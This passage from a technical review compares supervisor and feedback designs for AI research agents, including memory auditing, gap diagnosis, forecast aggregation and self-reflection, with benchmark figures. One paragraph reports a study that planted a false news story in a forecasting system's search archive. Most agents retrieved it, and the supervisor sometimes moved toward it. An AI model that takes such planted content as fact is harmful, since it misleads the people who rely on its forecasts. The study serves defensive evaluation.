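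Sun and He conclude that the bottleneck is extracting premises, not verifying them. The auditor can judge a premise once it has one, but it fails to extract a premise that the text never states. The figures support this for audits that start from the draft, and the drop to 0.13 suggests that better prompting won't easily fix the problem. The labels also matter. When Sun and He replaced the three labels with ones that recorded only agreement or contradiction, accuracy fell from 64.0% to 53.7%. A label of "contradicted" doesn't provide the current value, which the assistant needs for the repair.

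The held-out test used 100 scenarios from the same benchmark, each with a full history of 50 conversations. All versions had the same evidence, answering model and judge.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No audit | 37.3% |
| Rewrite the answer with a timeline of the user's facts | 51.7% |
| Full audit, with labels and repair orders | 68.0% |

Nearly half of the gain came from the timeline alone. This agrees with Dossier's results, where organising the findings accounted for much of the improvement. The diagnosis still added another 16.3 points.

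A later version adds a step in which a model proposes specific changes, such as "Seattle, then Austin", and supports each with two quotations from memory. Code checks that each quotation comes from a single entry and that the new entry is later than the old one. On all 400 scenarios with full histories, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2%, so extra computation explains little of the gain. However, Sun and He had used the whole benchmark while developing this version, so no unseen part remained for testing it.

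The gains were less clear elsewhere. On HorizonBench, a test about changing preferences, the full system raised accuracy from 30.8% to 45.8%, but the control reached 41.7%. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, the audit produced no gain.

The program's checks also miss proposals in which the quotations are real and in the right order but the new fact does not replace the old one. Sun and He gave it 290 of these, and it accepted every one. It rejected all 900 proposals with false quotations, reversed dates or broken reasoning. A research agent with the same checks could accept that Berg's appointment to the board ended Lind's term as chief executive, if both quotations were real and the dates fitted.

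An auditor that looks for outdated facts also flags some that are still current. On 72 questions from another memory test, the earlier version of StateAuditor lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 72.2%. The later version made far fewer false repairs, but it rewrote 80% of answers that had no conflict, mostly by adding unnecessary questions to the user. Restricting it to repairs cut that share to 3% and lowered its score on the main test by only about one point.

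### What carries over to research

None of these experiments involved an agent searching the web. The most useful idea for research is to start with the facts that have changed and ask whether they should change the plan. For example, the plan to search Orrin Ferries' own announcements for the reason the night route ended doesn't mention an owner, so a supervisor that checked only the plan's wording would find no claim about ownership. A supervisor that started from the sale to Maren Holdings would ask whether the new owner changes where the agent should look.

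The rule about dates needs more care when applied to a research agent. In a personal assistant's memory, a later conversation usually contains newer information about the same person, so the program can compare the dates of two entries. A research agent has to compare the dates of the events instead. It also has to weigh sources against each other, and StateAuditor has no way to choose between, for example, a regional newspaper and a trade website.

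The audit could also be hard to scale to research tasks. Only a limited number of a person's attributes, such as home city or job, matter to most requests, but a long research task may collect hundreds of facts. Checking every changed fact against every step of the plan would take a lot of computation and probably produce many false alarms. A supervisor could check only the facts that the question's requirements depend on, but Sun and He did not test this.

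### MemMA: naming what is missing

StateAuditor looks for facts in memory that the draft ignores. When memory or the search results lack a detail, the supervisor has to identify it precisely enough for the agent to find it. *MemMA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a system that answers questions about long conversations. Its supervisor, the Meta-Thinker, judges whether the retrieved memories are sufficient and, if they aren't, describes what is missing. The Query Reasoner turns that description into a new search of the stored memories, and the Answer Agent writes the answer.

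Before building the final system, Lin and colleagues compared three simpler versions. One question was "When did Melanie go to the museum?", and the correct answer was 5 July 2023. The first version searched once and replied that the conversation did not mention it. The second rewrote the query five times without diagnosing the problem. Its queries included "Melanie museum trip date" and "Melanie's museum visit history", which reword the same request, and the results drifted towards parks, beaches and camping.

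The third version had a planner, which identified the missing item as a date. The system then found the date in the first memory it had already retrieved, and stopped. The diagnosis helped here by specifying what would count as an answer, not by producing a better query. The planner had also guided how this version wrote its memory, which may be why the museum entry came first.

In two cases from the final system, diagnosing what was missing changed the search. When asked where a speaker named Caroline had moved from, an ordinary memory system answered "Her home country." MemMA identified the country's name as missing, searched for it and found Sweden. Another question was when Caroline went to an LGBTQ conference. The Meta-Thinker noted that the exact date was missing and that the memories might refer to two different conferences. The next queries therefore searched for the date and separated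 the two events, whereas rephrasing the question would have kept the ambiguity.

The Meta-Thinker can identify a missing detail but cannot recover it from memory if it was never stored. With a weaker memory system, it again identified the need for the name of Caroline's country, but the store had no entry for it. A research agent has an advantage because it can search the web for information missing from its notes.

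### How much the diagnosis adds

The evidence from the preliminary study is weak. Accuracy was 52.6% with a single search, 54.6% with rewriting without a diagnosis, and 59.2% with rewriting with the planner. These percentages match 80, 83 and 90 correct answers out of 152, the size of Lin and colleagues' main test set, whose questions all concern one conversation. The seven-answer difference between the two rewriting methods could easily be due to chance, and the planner's guidance on writing the memory may account for some of it.

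The final system did better. Running on GPT-4o-mini, it raised accuracy from 75.7% to 81.6% with a strong memory system called LightMem, and from 52.6% to 84.9% with a much simpler one. With the simpler memory, replacing the repeated searches with a single search cut accuracy to 70.4%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the version with no extra searches scored 79.0% in a separate test that varied the number of extra searches. Accuracy in that test peaked at 85.5% with two extra searches and fell to 81.6% with four. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to queries that drift from the question.

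With LightMem, the extra searches found little new evidence. On average, the retrieved memories contained 65.2% of the words in the correct answers before these searches and 66.4% after them, compared with 61.9% for LightMem alone. Most of the improvement in retrieved evidence therefore came before the first new query, probably from better notes.

MemMA improves its notes by testing them. After each conversation, a model writes five questions with answers from the text, and the system tries to answer them from memory. When it fails, it checks for duplicates and then adds the missing detail. In one case, the memory recorded a concert at a birthday party but not the performer, and the system added the name Matt Patterson after the test. The system closed 59 of the 64 gaps it detected. Without this step, accuracy with the simpler memory fell from 84.9% to 73.7%.

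This method could help research agents catch a miscopied date, such as a wrong year for Lind's appointment, because the answer to a question written from the company's announcement would differ from the year in the note. The check relies on rereading the source, so a model that misreads the page the same way twice would still miss the error. It also requires extra calls for every page, so an agent might reserve it for the pages that support its main claims.

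### Correct advice that had no effect

In one case from the preliminary study, the planner gave sensible advice, but the system still answered incorrectly, while the version without a planner answered correctly. The question was which activities Melanie takes part in, and the expected answer was pottery, camping, painting and swimming. The planner suggested covering several types of activity, but the Query Reasoner decided it had enough evidence and stopped. The Answer Agent then listed running, reading, violin and clarinet.

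Lin and colleagues explain that the planner's guidance was only advisory. In the final system, the Meta-Thinker decides whether the evidence is sufficient, so the Query Reasoner can no longer end the search early. The Answer Agent can still choose the wrong items from good evidence. StateAuditor addresses that later failure by checking the assistant's draft.

Researchers can't tell from a score for the whole system whether the supervisor missed a gap or the agent ignored one that the supervisor correctly identified. They would have to record separately whether the diagnosis was right, whether the next query was based on it, and whether the final answer used the query's results.

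### What a search plan needs

MemMA's prompts specify that the Query Reasoner should receive the most important gap, the precision needed for any date, the names and dates the query must contain, and the terms that earlier searches have exhausted. The Query Reasoner then writes one query for that gap. A research agent needs a few more items, because its sources vary in quality and its conflicts may stay unresolved. An order for the dispute over Orrin's chief executive might look like this.

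| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Defect | Notes 2 and 3 disagree about who was chief executive in September 2023 |
| Missing item | The month in which Tomas Berg took over |
| Terms to include | Orrin Ferries, Tomas Berg, 2023 |
| Searches to avoid | "Orrin Ferries chief executive", which returned the same two articles |
| Where to look | Company announcements and official registers |
| Finished when | A dated source gives the month of the handover |
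| If the search fails | Keep both notes, mark them as disputed and report the conflict |

The order asks for a month because the user wants a list of chief executives with dates, and the exact day would add little. After each search, MemMA applies a similar test to decide whether to run another. The Meta-Thinker may call a question unanswerable only if the missing fact or unresolved contradiction would change the final answer. This keeps the supervisor from using up the search budget on every gap in memory.

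The program that runs the agent also has to enforce the supervisor's order, for example by preventing the agent from finishing until the item has a dated source or is labeled "disputed". But enforcement makes a wrong diagnosis more damaging, and StateAuditor's false alarms show that some diagnoses will be wrong. The agent therefore needs a way to reject an order by citing evidence that the supervisor overlooked.

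## AIA Forecaster: searching to settle disagreements between parallel runs

A supervisor that reads only one agent's memory can't catch an error that fits with everything else in it, such as a wrong year for Ana Lind's appointment. A second agent working on the same question might get the year right, and the two memories would then disagree. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses such disagreements to decide what to search for. The system comes from the investment firm Bridgewater and estimates the probability of future events, such as whether a swimmer will still hold a world record in a month.

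Ten agents research the question independently, all using the same underlying model, OpenAI's o3 by default. Each agent chooses its queries based on what it has already found, and finishes with a probability and its reasoning. The supervisor reads all ten results and lists the points on which they disagree. It then runs searches on those points, often to check a claim or look up a base rate (how often events of that kind happen). Finally, it gives its own probability and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. The system uses the supervisor's probability if that confidence is high, and otherwise uses the average of the ten agents' probabilities.

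The list of disagreements is *D*, and the supervisor's queries are *S*. Unlike the supervisors in the earlier sections, this one runs the searches itself, and the agents never resume their work.

### One question, step by step

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) gives a real example of runs that diverged. In January 2025, President Trump ordered that the Gulf of Mexico be renamed the Gulf of America. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the new name before 1 July. Murphy's system ran five agents and averaged their forecasts without a supervisor.

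One agent lowered its forecast to 5% after its first search because attempts to rename places usually fail. It raised the forecast to 65% when it found that Google Maps had changed its label, and several more searches were inconclusive. Just before answering, it concluded that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which can take years to update, and cut its forecast to 28%. The other four agents missed this point and averaged about 64%, so the mean of all five was 57%. WorldAtlas did not display the name in time.

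Suppose AIA Forecaster's supervisor had received these five results. It would go through four steps:

1. It notes that one agent expects a long delay because of the fixed images, while the others haven't considered how the site makes its maps.
2. It searches for how WorldAtlas produces its maps and how long earlier name changes took to appear.
3. If it finds good evidence of fixed images, it might settle on 28%. With high confidence, this replaces the average. With medium confidence, the 57% stands.
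4. The system adjusts the result with a fixed formula, because language models tend to hedge towards 50%.

The formula, a form of Platt scaling, pushes a probability *p* away from 50%:

adjusted *p* = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ), with *a* = √3 ≈ 1.73

It would turn 28% into 16%, and 57% into 62%. The final forecast would therefore depend heavily on the supervisor's confidence rating. That is a concern because *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that models' reported confidence in their own forecasts was a poor guide to accuracy.

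### The Brier score

The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = [(*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *o*ₙ)²] / *n*

Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The 57% forecast for WorldAtlas scores 0.57², or 0.325, while the 28% forecast scores 0.078. If the forecaster who said 57% also gave 80% to an event that happened, that second forecast would score 0.04, and the forecaster's average would be 0.18.

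### Does the supervisor beat a simple average?

Alur and colleagues compared several ways of combining the ten forecasts on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test, and scored each one before the final adjustment.

| Method | Brier score | Difference from simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor that searches | 0.1125 | −0.0015 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 | −0.0002 |
| Simple average | 0.1140 | |
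| Supervisor that does not search | 0.1168 | +0.0028 |
| Supervisor that must pick one of the ten | 0.1191 | +0.0051 |

The two supervisors that couldn't search did worse than the simple average. When Alur and colleagues read the reasoning, they found that the models gave too much weight to outlying opinions. The supervisor that had to pick one forecast chose one of the three worst on 7.2% of the questions.

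New evidence seems to help, but only the searching supervisor had a rule to fall back on the average whenever its confidence was not high. The comparison doesn't include a supervisor with the same rule but no search, which might also have come close to the average.

The searching supervisor beat all ten forecasts on 3.8% of the questions, or about 19, which is a better sign that the searches found something useful. An average can never do this because it always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts. The supervisor that reasoned over the forecasts without searching did it on about three questions. The searching supervisor may also have moved its forecast too far in the wrong direction on other questions.

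The overall gain is still tiny. Over 498 questions, a difference of 0.0015 adds up to a total squared error of about 0.75. Correcting a single forecast from 90% to 25%, for an event that didn't happen, would reduce the total by the same amount.

Alur and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. They do test a larger one, the 0.0034 between the full system and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) on the same questions, and it could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). The supervisor's smaller gain over the average could still be real, because the two forecasts are identical unless the supervisor is highly confident, which removes much of the noise. But the report gives two different scores for a single forecast drawn at random from the ten, 0.1182 and 0.1199, in different tables. These differ by more than the supervisor's gain, although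 an average of ten forecasts should vary less than a single one.

Other parts of the system improve the score more. Letting the agents search lowered it from 0.1230 to 0.1140, and averaging ten forecasts improved it by at least 0.004 over using one. The final adjustment lowered the simple average's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The full system's published score is the same, so it is unclear whether the supervisor adds anything after this adjustment.

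Murphy tried the same kind of supervisor on ForecastBench questions and found that it did worse than a simple average. The test was preliminary, and Murphy gives no figures and doesn't mention the rule about high confidence. Together, the results make a good case for running several agents and averaging their forecasts, but a weak case for adding the supervisor.

### What a disagreement can reveal

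Disagreement is still a sensible place to look for defects. The agents have the same question and the same backbone, so if their answers differ, they must have found different evidence or interpreted it differently. When two claims are incompatible, at least one is wrong, and the supervisor can notice the conflict without a list of requirements. Comparing runs can also show what some of them missed. Four of the five WorldAtlas agents hadn't considered the fixed images, and a supervisor that read only one of those four agents' memories would have had little reason to ask about the images.

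The spread of the probabilities is less informative than the claims behind them. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* found that forecasts tended to be worse when repeated runs varied more, but this relationship was weaker when the variation was large.

A wide spread may also just mean that the question is hard. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, compared 928 investment forecasts by a council of seven AI advisers with what prices later did. The average error rose from 10.31 percentage points in the quarter of cases where the advisers disagreed least to 21.05 in the quarter where they disagreed most. But the error from predicting no change in price rose almost identically, from 9.89 to 21.15. The advisers disagreed most about volatile assets, which are hard for anyone to forecast. A supervisor that searched wherever the spread was wide could use up its budget on questions that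 no available source can settle. It would do better to look for a specific claim that a source could confirm or refute.

### When every run makes the same mistake

Some errors produce no disagreement at all. Suppose the best possible forecast is *t*, all the agents share an error *b*, and agent *i* also has an error of its own, *e*ᵢ:

*x*ᵢ = *t* + *b* + *e*ᵢ

The difference between two agents' forecasts is then

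*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ = *e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ

Comparing the forecasts can't reveal an error that all the agents share, however many agents there are, because that error cancels out in the differences between forecasts. Averaging shrinks only the agents' individual errors, so the shared error remains.

In AIA Forecaster, for example, all ten agents tend to hedge, so their hedging causes no disagreement for the supervisor to investigate. The fixed formula corrects the hedging without new evidence and improves the score by 0.0064, about four times the supervisor's gain.

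Shared errors are common even among different models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using stronger models may therefore leave fewer disagreements for a supervisor to settle, without removing the errors the models share. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in numerical estimates, where the average errors of two models on the same items had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme items.

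Agents can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same source. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, rebuilt AIA Forecaster with newer models and put a false news story in the archive it searched. At least one of the ten agents retrieved the story in 88% of runs. The supervisor came across it in 78% of runs, so its extra searches offered little protection.

In a separate test, the researchers gave the story to every agent and to the supervisor. In its reasoning, the supervisor noted the thin sourcing in 29% of runs, but it replaced the average in only 10 of 300 runs. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor replaced the average in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved towards the false story. The confidence rule stops a supervisor's bad ideas from replacing the average, but it can also discard a justified doubt.

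The same thing could happen with Orrin Ferries. If ten agents took the date of Tomas Berg's appointment from the same newspaper article, they would agree but have only one source between them. A supervisor should therefore count independent sources rather than agents. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations report how much the agents' evidence overlaps. It also cites work in which giving each agent different evidence prevented herding. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) builds this into the plan by splitting a question into several angles and sending each agent to find different evidence.

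### AuditForecast: checking for double counting inside one forecast

A single agent can also count the same evidence more than once. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuditForecast, which is meant to prevent this by making an agent set out its forecast as a calculation. The agent starts with a base probability, taken from a statistical model where one is suitable. It then lists other factors that could change the outcome and gives each a multiplier for the odds (the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't).

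Each factor has to pass two checks. The scope check tests whether the base probability already takes the factor into account. The independence check tests whether two factors have the same underlying cause. If they do, the agent merges them or drops one.

One question was whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. The price was $296.71, and a model based on the price and its volatility gave a base probability of 23.6%, or odds of 0.308. The agent then added three factors:

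- Futures contracts on the main US share indexes had fallen, which suggested a weak day for the market (× 0.85).
- Apple had repeatedly risen above $300 during the day but closed above it only once (× 0.78).
- The company had reported strong earnings and planned to buy back shares (× 1.12).

The final odds were 0.308 × 0.85 × 0.78 × 1.12 = 0.229, which is a probability of 19%. Apple did not close above $300. Three general research agents had estimated probabilities between 43% and 75%.

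The scope check would stop the agent from adding Apple's recent volatility as a factor, since the model already uses it. The independence check matters for the futures contracts on three indexes, which had fallen and which the agent treated as one factor. If it had applied 0.85 once for each index, the forecast would have dropped to 14%, even though the three declines largely reflect the same news.

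Cao and colleagues tested the checks on 37 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The full system had a Brier score of 0.0764, compared with 0.0817 without the scope check and 0.0824 without the independence check. With so few events, these differences could easily be due to chance. Changing one forecast from 50% to 20%, for an event that didn't happen, would change the score by about as much as removing either check did.

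AuditForecast and AIA Forecaster answered different questions, so these scores also don't show that AuditForecast is better. With the same backbone, GPT-5.4, AuditForecast scored 0.1225 on a larger set of 562 Polymarket questions, including 0.0950 on questions about shares and 0.2517 on questions about sports. Murphy estimates that differences in question difficulty account for 62% of the variance in forecasting performance.

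AuditForecast has no separate supervisor. The agent follows instructions to check its own factors and must explain in its report why the base probability doesn't already account for each one, so the method is closer to self-reflection. It can catch evidence the agent counted twice, but it is less suited to finding what the agent left out. Cao and colleagues used a model to review share forecasts after the outcomes were known and found that the agent had included 74% of the important factors it could have known about.

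The agent's searches had turned up some of the missing factors. News of a ceasefire involving Iran was a major reason the market rose in April 2026, but the agent listed it as a factor in only about half of its forecasts for shares on 22 April. The two checks would miss this because they examine one forecast at a time. A supervisor that compared the forecasts would detect that only about half relied on the ceasefire, and could check why.

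## Feedback from outside compared with self-reflection in Open Deep Research

The agent in AuditForecast checks its own factors, which works only if a model can find faults in its own work. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether research agents can do this. Each agent revised the same report twice, once without being told what was wrong and once with outside feedback. The feedback led to much larger gains, but the revisions also destroyed good material, and the feedback relied on a grading rubric that a supervisor in real use would not have.

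### Earlier work on self-correction

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer questions, review their answers and try again. On a sample of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies that found gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. They argued that this figure reflects the performance of a checker that already knows the answers rather than that of the model.

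They also found that one earlier study had described the task more fully in its feedback than in its first prompt. When they moved the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on a writing task without revision and 75.1 after self-correction.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. Models struggled to find even clear-cut mistakes in a chain of reasoning, but did much better at correcting a mistake once they knew where it was. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still had trouble locating errors in students' solutions, even with a correct solution to compare against. However, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning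 and found that the models often corrected them as they continued. That is a different task from reviewing a finished answer, but it suggests that models have some ability to notice errors.

The same contrast appears with longer answers. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems and graded their answers against checklists. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 points over five turns when it revised its answers without feedback. Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 79.7 points, to 98.4%, when it was told after each turn which checklist items it had missed. A research agent has a harder job than these models did, because it still has to find the evidence after learning what is missing.

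### The agent and the tasks

Sabharwal and colleagues used Open Deep Research, an open-source agent system from the software company LangChain. A planner turns the user's question into a research brief. A component called the Supervisor mainly coordinates the work, splitting the brief into subtasks. Researcher agents then search the web and condense what they find, and a reporter writes the final report with citations. The team ran the system on three language models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

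The tasks came from *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark of 100 research tasks based on real requests to the research agent of the search company Perplexity. Perplexity chose requests that had left users dissatisfied, removed personal details and often widened the scope. Experts then wrote a rubric for each task, with an average of 39 criteria. About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover breadth and depth of analysis, presentation, and citations. A model judge decides whether the report meets each criterion, and the score is

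score = 100 × (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 100. About a tenth of the criteria describe faults, such as an unsupported claim, and have negative weights. A report satisfies one of these by avoiding the fault.

Sabharwal and colleagues sampled 50 tasks with 1,998 criteria in all. Each agent wrote a first report and then revised it in two separate ways. In self-reflection, the only feedback was "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." In the other, the agent received a diagnosis of the gaps in its research, revised the report, and then revised this new version after another diagnosis.

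### How Research Gap Inference works

The diagnosis comes from a method called Research Gap Inference. The judge, GPT-5.2, first grades the report against the rubric and briefly explains each failure. GPT-4.1 then receives the question and the grading results for accuracy, analysis and citations. It doesn't receive the results for presentation, because they reveal little about how the agent did its research.

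GPT-4.1 groups the criteria by topic and compares those the report satisfied with those it failed. If a report mentions a law but gets its provisions wrong or leaves them out, the agent probably found the topic but didn't look closely enough. If it fails every criterion on the law, the agent may have missed the topic entirely. The citation results can help explain a failure, for instance by showing that the agent relied on secondary sources.

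GPT-4.1 uses this analysis to write a short message with two or three themes, and only this message goes to the agent. GPT-4.1 may suggest where to look and what kind of evidence to seek, but it must not give the missing figures, name the documents to cite or repeat the judge's explanations.

One task was to describe research on detecting deepfakes, including the laws that apply to them. The agent, GPT-4.1, scored 50.0 on its first report. The feedback was to describe specific detection systems, work from the text of the laws, and give figures for how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory. In its revision, the agent added the formal identifier of the EU's AI Act, the date by which companies must comply with the relevant duties, and a figure for the drop in detection performance. The score rose to 79.0, although the agent also removed a correct statistic about harm to women.

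The method separates diagnosing problems from giving instructions, as a supervisor does. But it works from the grading of a finished report and does not read the agent's plan, notes or trajectory, so any gap it identifies in the research process is a guess based on the result.

### Counting gains and losses

A revision can satisfy new criteria and lose old ones at the same time, so Sabharwal and colleagues count the two separately:

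Incorporation rate = criteria newly satisfied / criteria previously unsatisfied

Regression rate = criteria lost / criteria previously satisfied

Suppose a rubric has 40 criteria and the first report satisfies 20. The revised report satisfies 7 of the other 20 but fails 3 that the first report satisfied. The incorporation rate is 7/20 (35%), the regression rate is 3/20 (15%), and the net gain is 4 criteria.

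### The results

The table shows the average scores, with the change from the previous report in brackets. For self-reflection and the first round of feedback, the previous report is the agent's first report.

| Backbone | First report | Self-reflection | One round of feedback | Two rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.76 | 40.18 (+2.42) | 53.11 (+15.35) | 54.45 (+1.34) |
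| GPT-4.1 | 44.77 | 44.86 (+0.09) | 56.19 (+11.42) | 51.22 (−4.97) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.20 | 56.66 (−0.54) | 65.35 (+8.15) | 69.36 (+4.01) |

Self-reflection made little difference, while one round of feedback helped every backbone. The gains were largest for breadth and depth of analysis, at 16 to 30 points, and factual accuracy improved by 8 to 14 points. Presentation, which the feedback did not cover, improved for one backbone and got worse for the other two. The content of the feedback therefore probably mattered, not just the chance to write a second draft.

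The better backbones gained fewer points, partly because they had less to gain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the smallest increase but the highest incorporation rate, at 39.6%, compared with 34.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. None of the three is among the strongest current models. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a DRACO score of 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5, though with a different judge, and the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points. It is unknown how much a model at that level would gain from the same feedback.

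Feedback also can't help when the agent fails to find the evidence. One task required the agent to compare the cash flow of CME Group, a financial exchange company, in the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. The first report used annual figures from third-party websites and scored 14.0. After feedback to use quarterly filings, the agent found the 2024 figure but said the 2025 figure was unavailable, so it couldn't complete the calculations that depended on it. It also replaced a correct figure for net income with a wrong one and left a $500 million debt out of its list. The score fell to 10.1.

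### More searching in the wrong places

The counts of criteria show why self-reflection achieved so little.

| Backbone | Type of revision | Criteria gained | Criteria lost | Net gain | Search calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Self-reflection | 174 | 112 | +62 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Feedback | 393 | 126 | +267 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Self-reflection | 158 | 145 | +13 | 7.2 |
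| GPT-4.1 | Feedback | 374 | 166 | +208 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Self-reflection | 199 | 198 | +1 | 32.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Feedback | 301 | 166 | +135 | 31.8 |

The losses were similar with and without feedback, but the gains were 1.5 to more than 2 times as large when the agent had a diagnosis.

GPT-4.1 made more search calls under self-reflection than for the first report (7.2, up from 5.8), as did DeepSeek-V4-Flash (32.3, up from 23.4), while GPT-4.1-mini made slightly fewer. The extra searches evidently did not address the parts of the question that needed them.

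DeepSeek-V4-Flash provides a rough control for the amount of searching, because it made about the same number of search calls in both conditions. Its net gain was 1 criterion without the diagnosis and 135 with it. However, one call can contain several queries, and the agent visited 631 different pages per task with feedback, compared with 379 under self-reflection. The diagnosis may have led the agent to write more varied queries, but some of the gain could also come from reading more pages.

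### Why the second round helped less

Open Deep Research cannot edit a report. For each revision, it plans, searches and writes again, with the old report and the feedback in its prompt. It does not keep its earlier notes, so any finding that the first report left out is lost. The prompt instructed the agents to keep everything that was still valid, but they often failed to do so.

In the second round, GPT-4.1 stopped meeting 23.6% of the criteria it had satisfied. Sabharwal and colleagues compared the reports from before and after that round to see how much of the text and how many of the sources remained.

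| Backbone | Cited pages kept | Five-word sequences kept | Regression rate | Net gain in criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2% | 6.6% | 18.6% | +26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0% | 1.8% | 23.6% | −62 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.0% | 26.7% | 9.0% | +74 |

GPT-4.1 practically wrote a new report each time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept more content and lost less, and its incorporation rate was slightly higher than that of the other two models. This explanation is plausible, but three backbones are too few to demonstrate it. Sabharwal and colleagues add that DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses more computation to preserve content, but it already used about three times as many input tokens for its first report, when it had nothing to preserve.

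Some slowdown would occur even if the rates of gain and loss stayed the same. Let *s* be the share of criteria that the report already satisfies, *I* the incorporation rate and *R* the regression rate. The share then changes by

*I*(1 − *s*) − *Rs*

As the report improves, the first term shrinks and the second grows. Gains and losses cancel out when

*s* = *I* / (*I* + *R*)

With GPT-4.1's rates in the second round, the break-even point was 54% of criteria. Its report satisfied about 60% before the round, so the report got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's break-even point was 78%, and its report started the round at 69%. Lower losses therefore raise the level that repeated revision can reach, even if the diagnosis doesn't improve.

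The two GPT models mostly improved on tasks where the previous report had scored poorly. For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved in the second round had averaged 44.7 beforehand, and those that got worse had averaged 66.2. Sabharwal and colleagues conclude that another revision helps most when much is left to fix. But chance would produce a similar pattern, since an agent that starts again after an unusually good report will probably write a worse one. A control in which the agent answered the question again without seeing the old report would show how much of the loss comes from revision and how much from ordinary variation between runs.

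### Would local edits avoid the losses?

One remedy is to change only the parts of a report that need it, as TimelineReasoner does when it researches a short stretch of a timeline and then merges it into the draft. The evidence suggests that this would help, but that instructions alone won't ensure that an agent does it.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found similar damage in five research agents, including Open Deep Research. The feedback asked for specific missing content or for a change of format. The agents carried out more than 90% of the requests in most cases. This figure is not comparable with the incorporation rates above, which count every unsatisfied criterion, whether or not the feedback addressed it. The agents damaged 16% to 28% of the content they had already covered, averaged over content requests, format requests and self-reflection. Open Deep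 Research did worst with requests for one piece of content, after which it fully or partly lost 38.6% of the criteria it had covered.

Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies on two of the agents. One turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model with a search tool. For OpenAI's agent, damage from content requests fell from 29.6% to 16.1% with the plan and to 10.7% with the separate reviser. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 26 points with the plan and 30 with the reviser, more than the 22 points it fell when the agent revised its report in the usual way.

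*ScaffoldAgent* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds local revision into the system. Its agent stores evidence under the headings of an outline. When a user asks for a change, the agent finds the affected headings, searches again if necessary and rewrites only those sections. On 100 follow-up requests, it scored 72.6 out of 100. A simpler agent scored 59.7 when it rewrote the whole report and 56.8 when it started the research again. Yang and colleagues call this test preliminary. The simpler agent also had no outline with evidence attached, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the editing method.

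Tools for editing files may not be enough to protect the rest of a document. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to make changes to a document and then undo them, with 20 edits in total. Three of the strongest models at the time corrupted about 25% of the content on average. When four models were given tools for reading and writing files and running code, they scored about 6 points lower than without them. They often used the tools to rewrite whole files. This was a difficult test for local editing, since many tasks required changes throughout the document, such as splitting a ledger by type of expense. The tools were also basic, and better-designed ones might do more.

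It would be safer for the program to copy every unaffected section and its citations unchanged, so that the model never has to reproduce them. A supervisor could then compare the old and new versions of the other sections and require a reason for each missing claim. Local edits can still make the report contradict itself when one finding affects several sections. If the agent finds that Maren Holdings already owned Orrin Ferries when the night route ended, it has to update both the ownership section and the route section.

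### Feedback without the rubric

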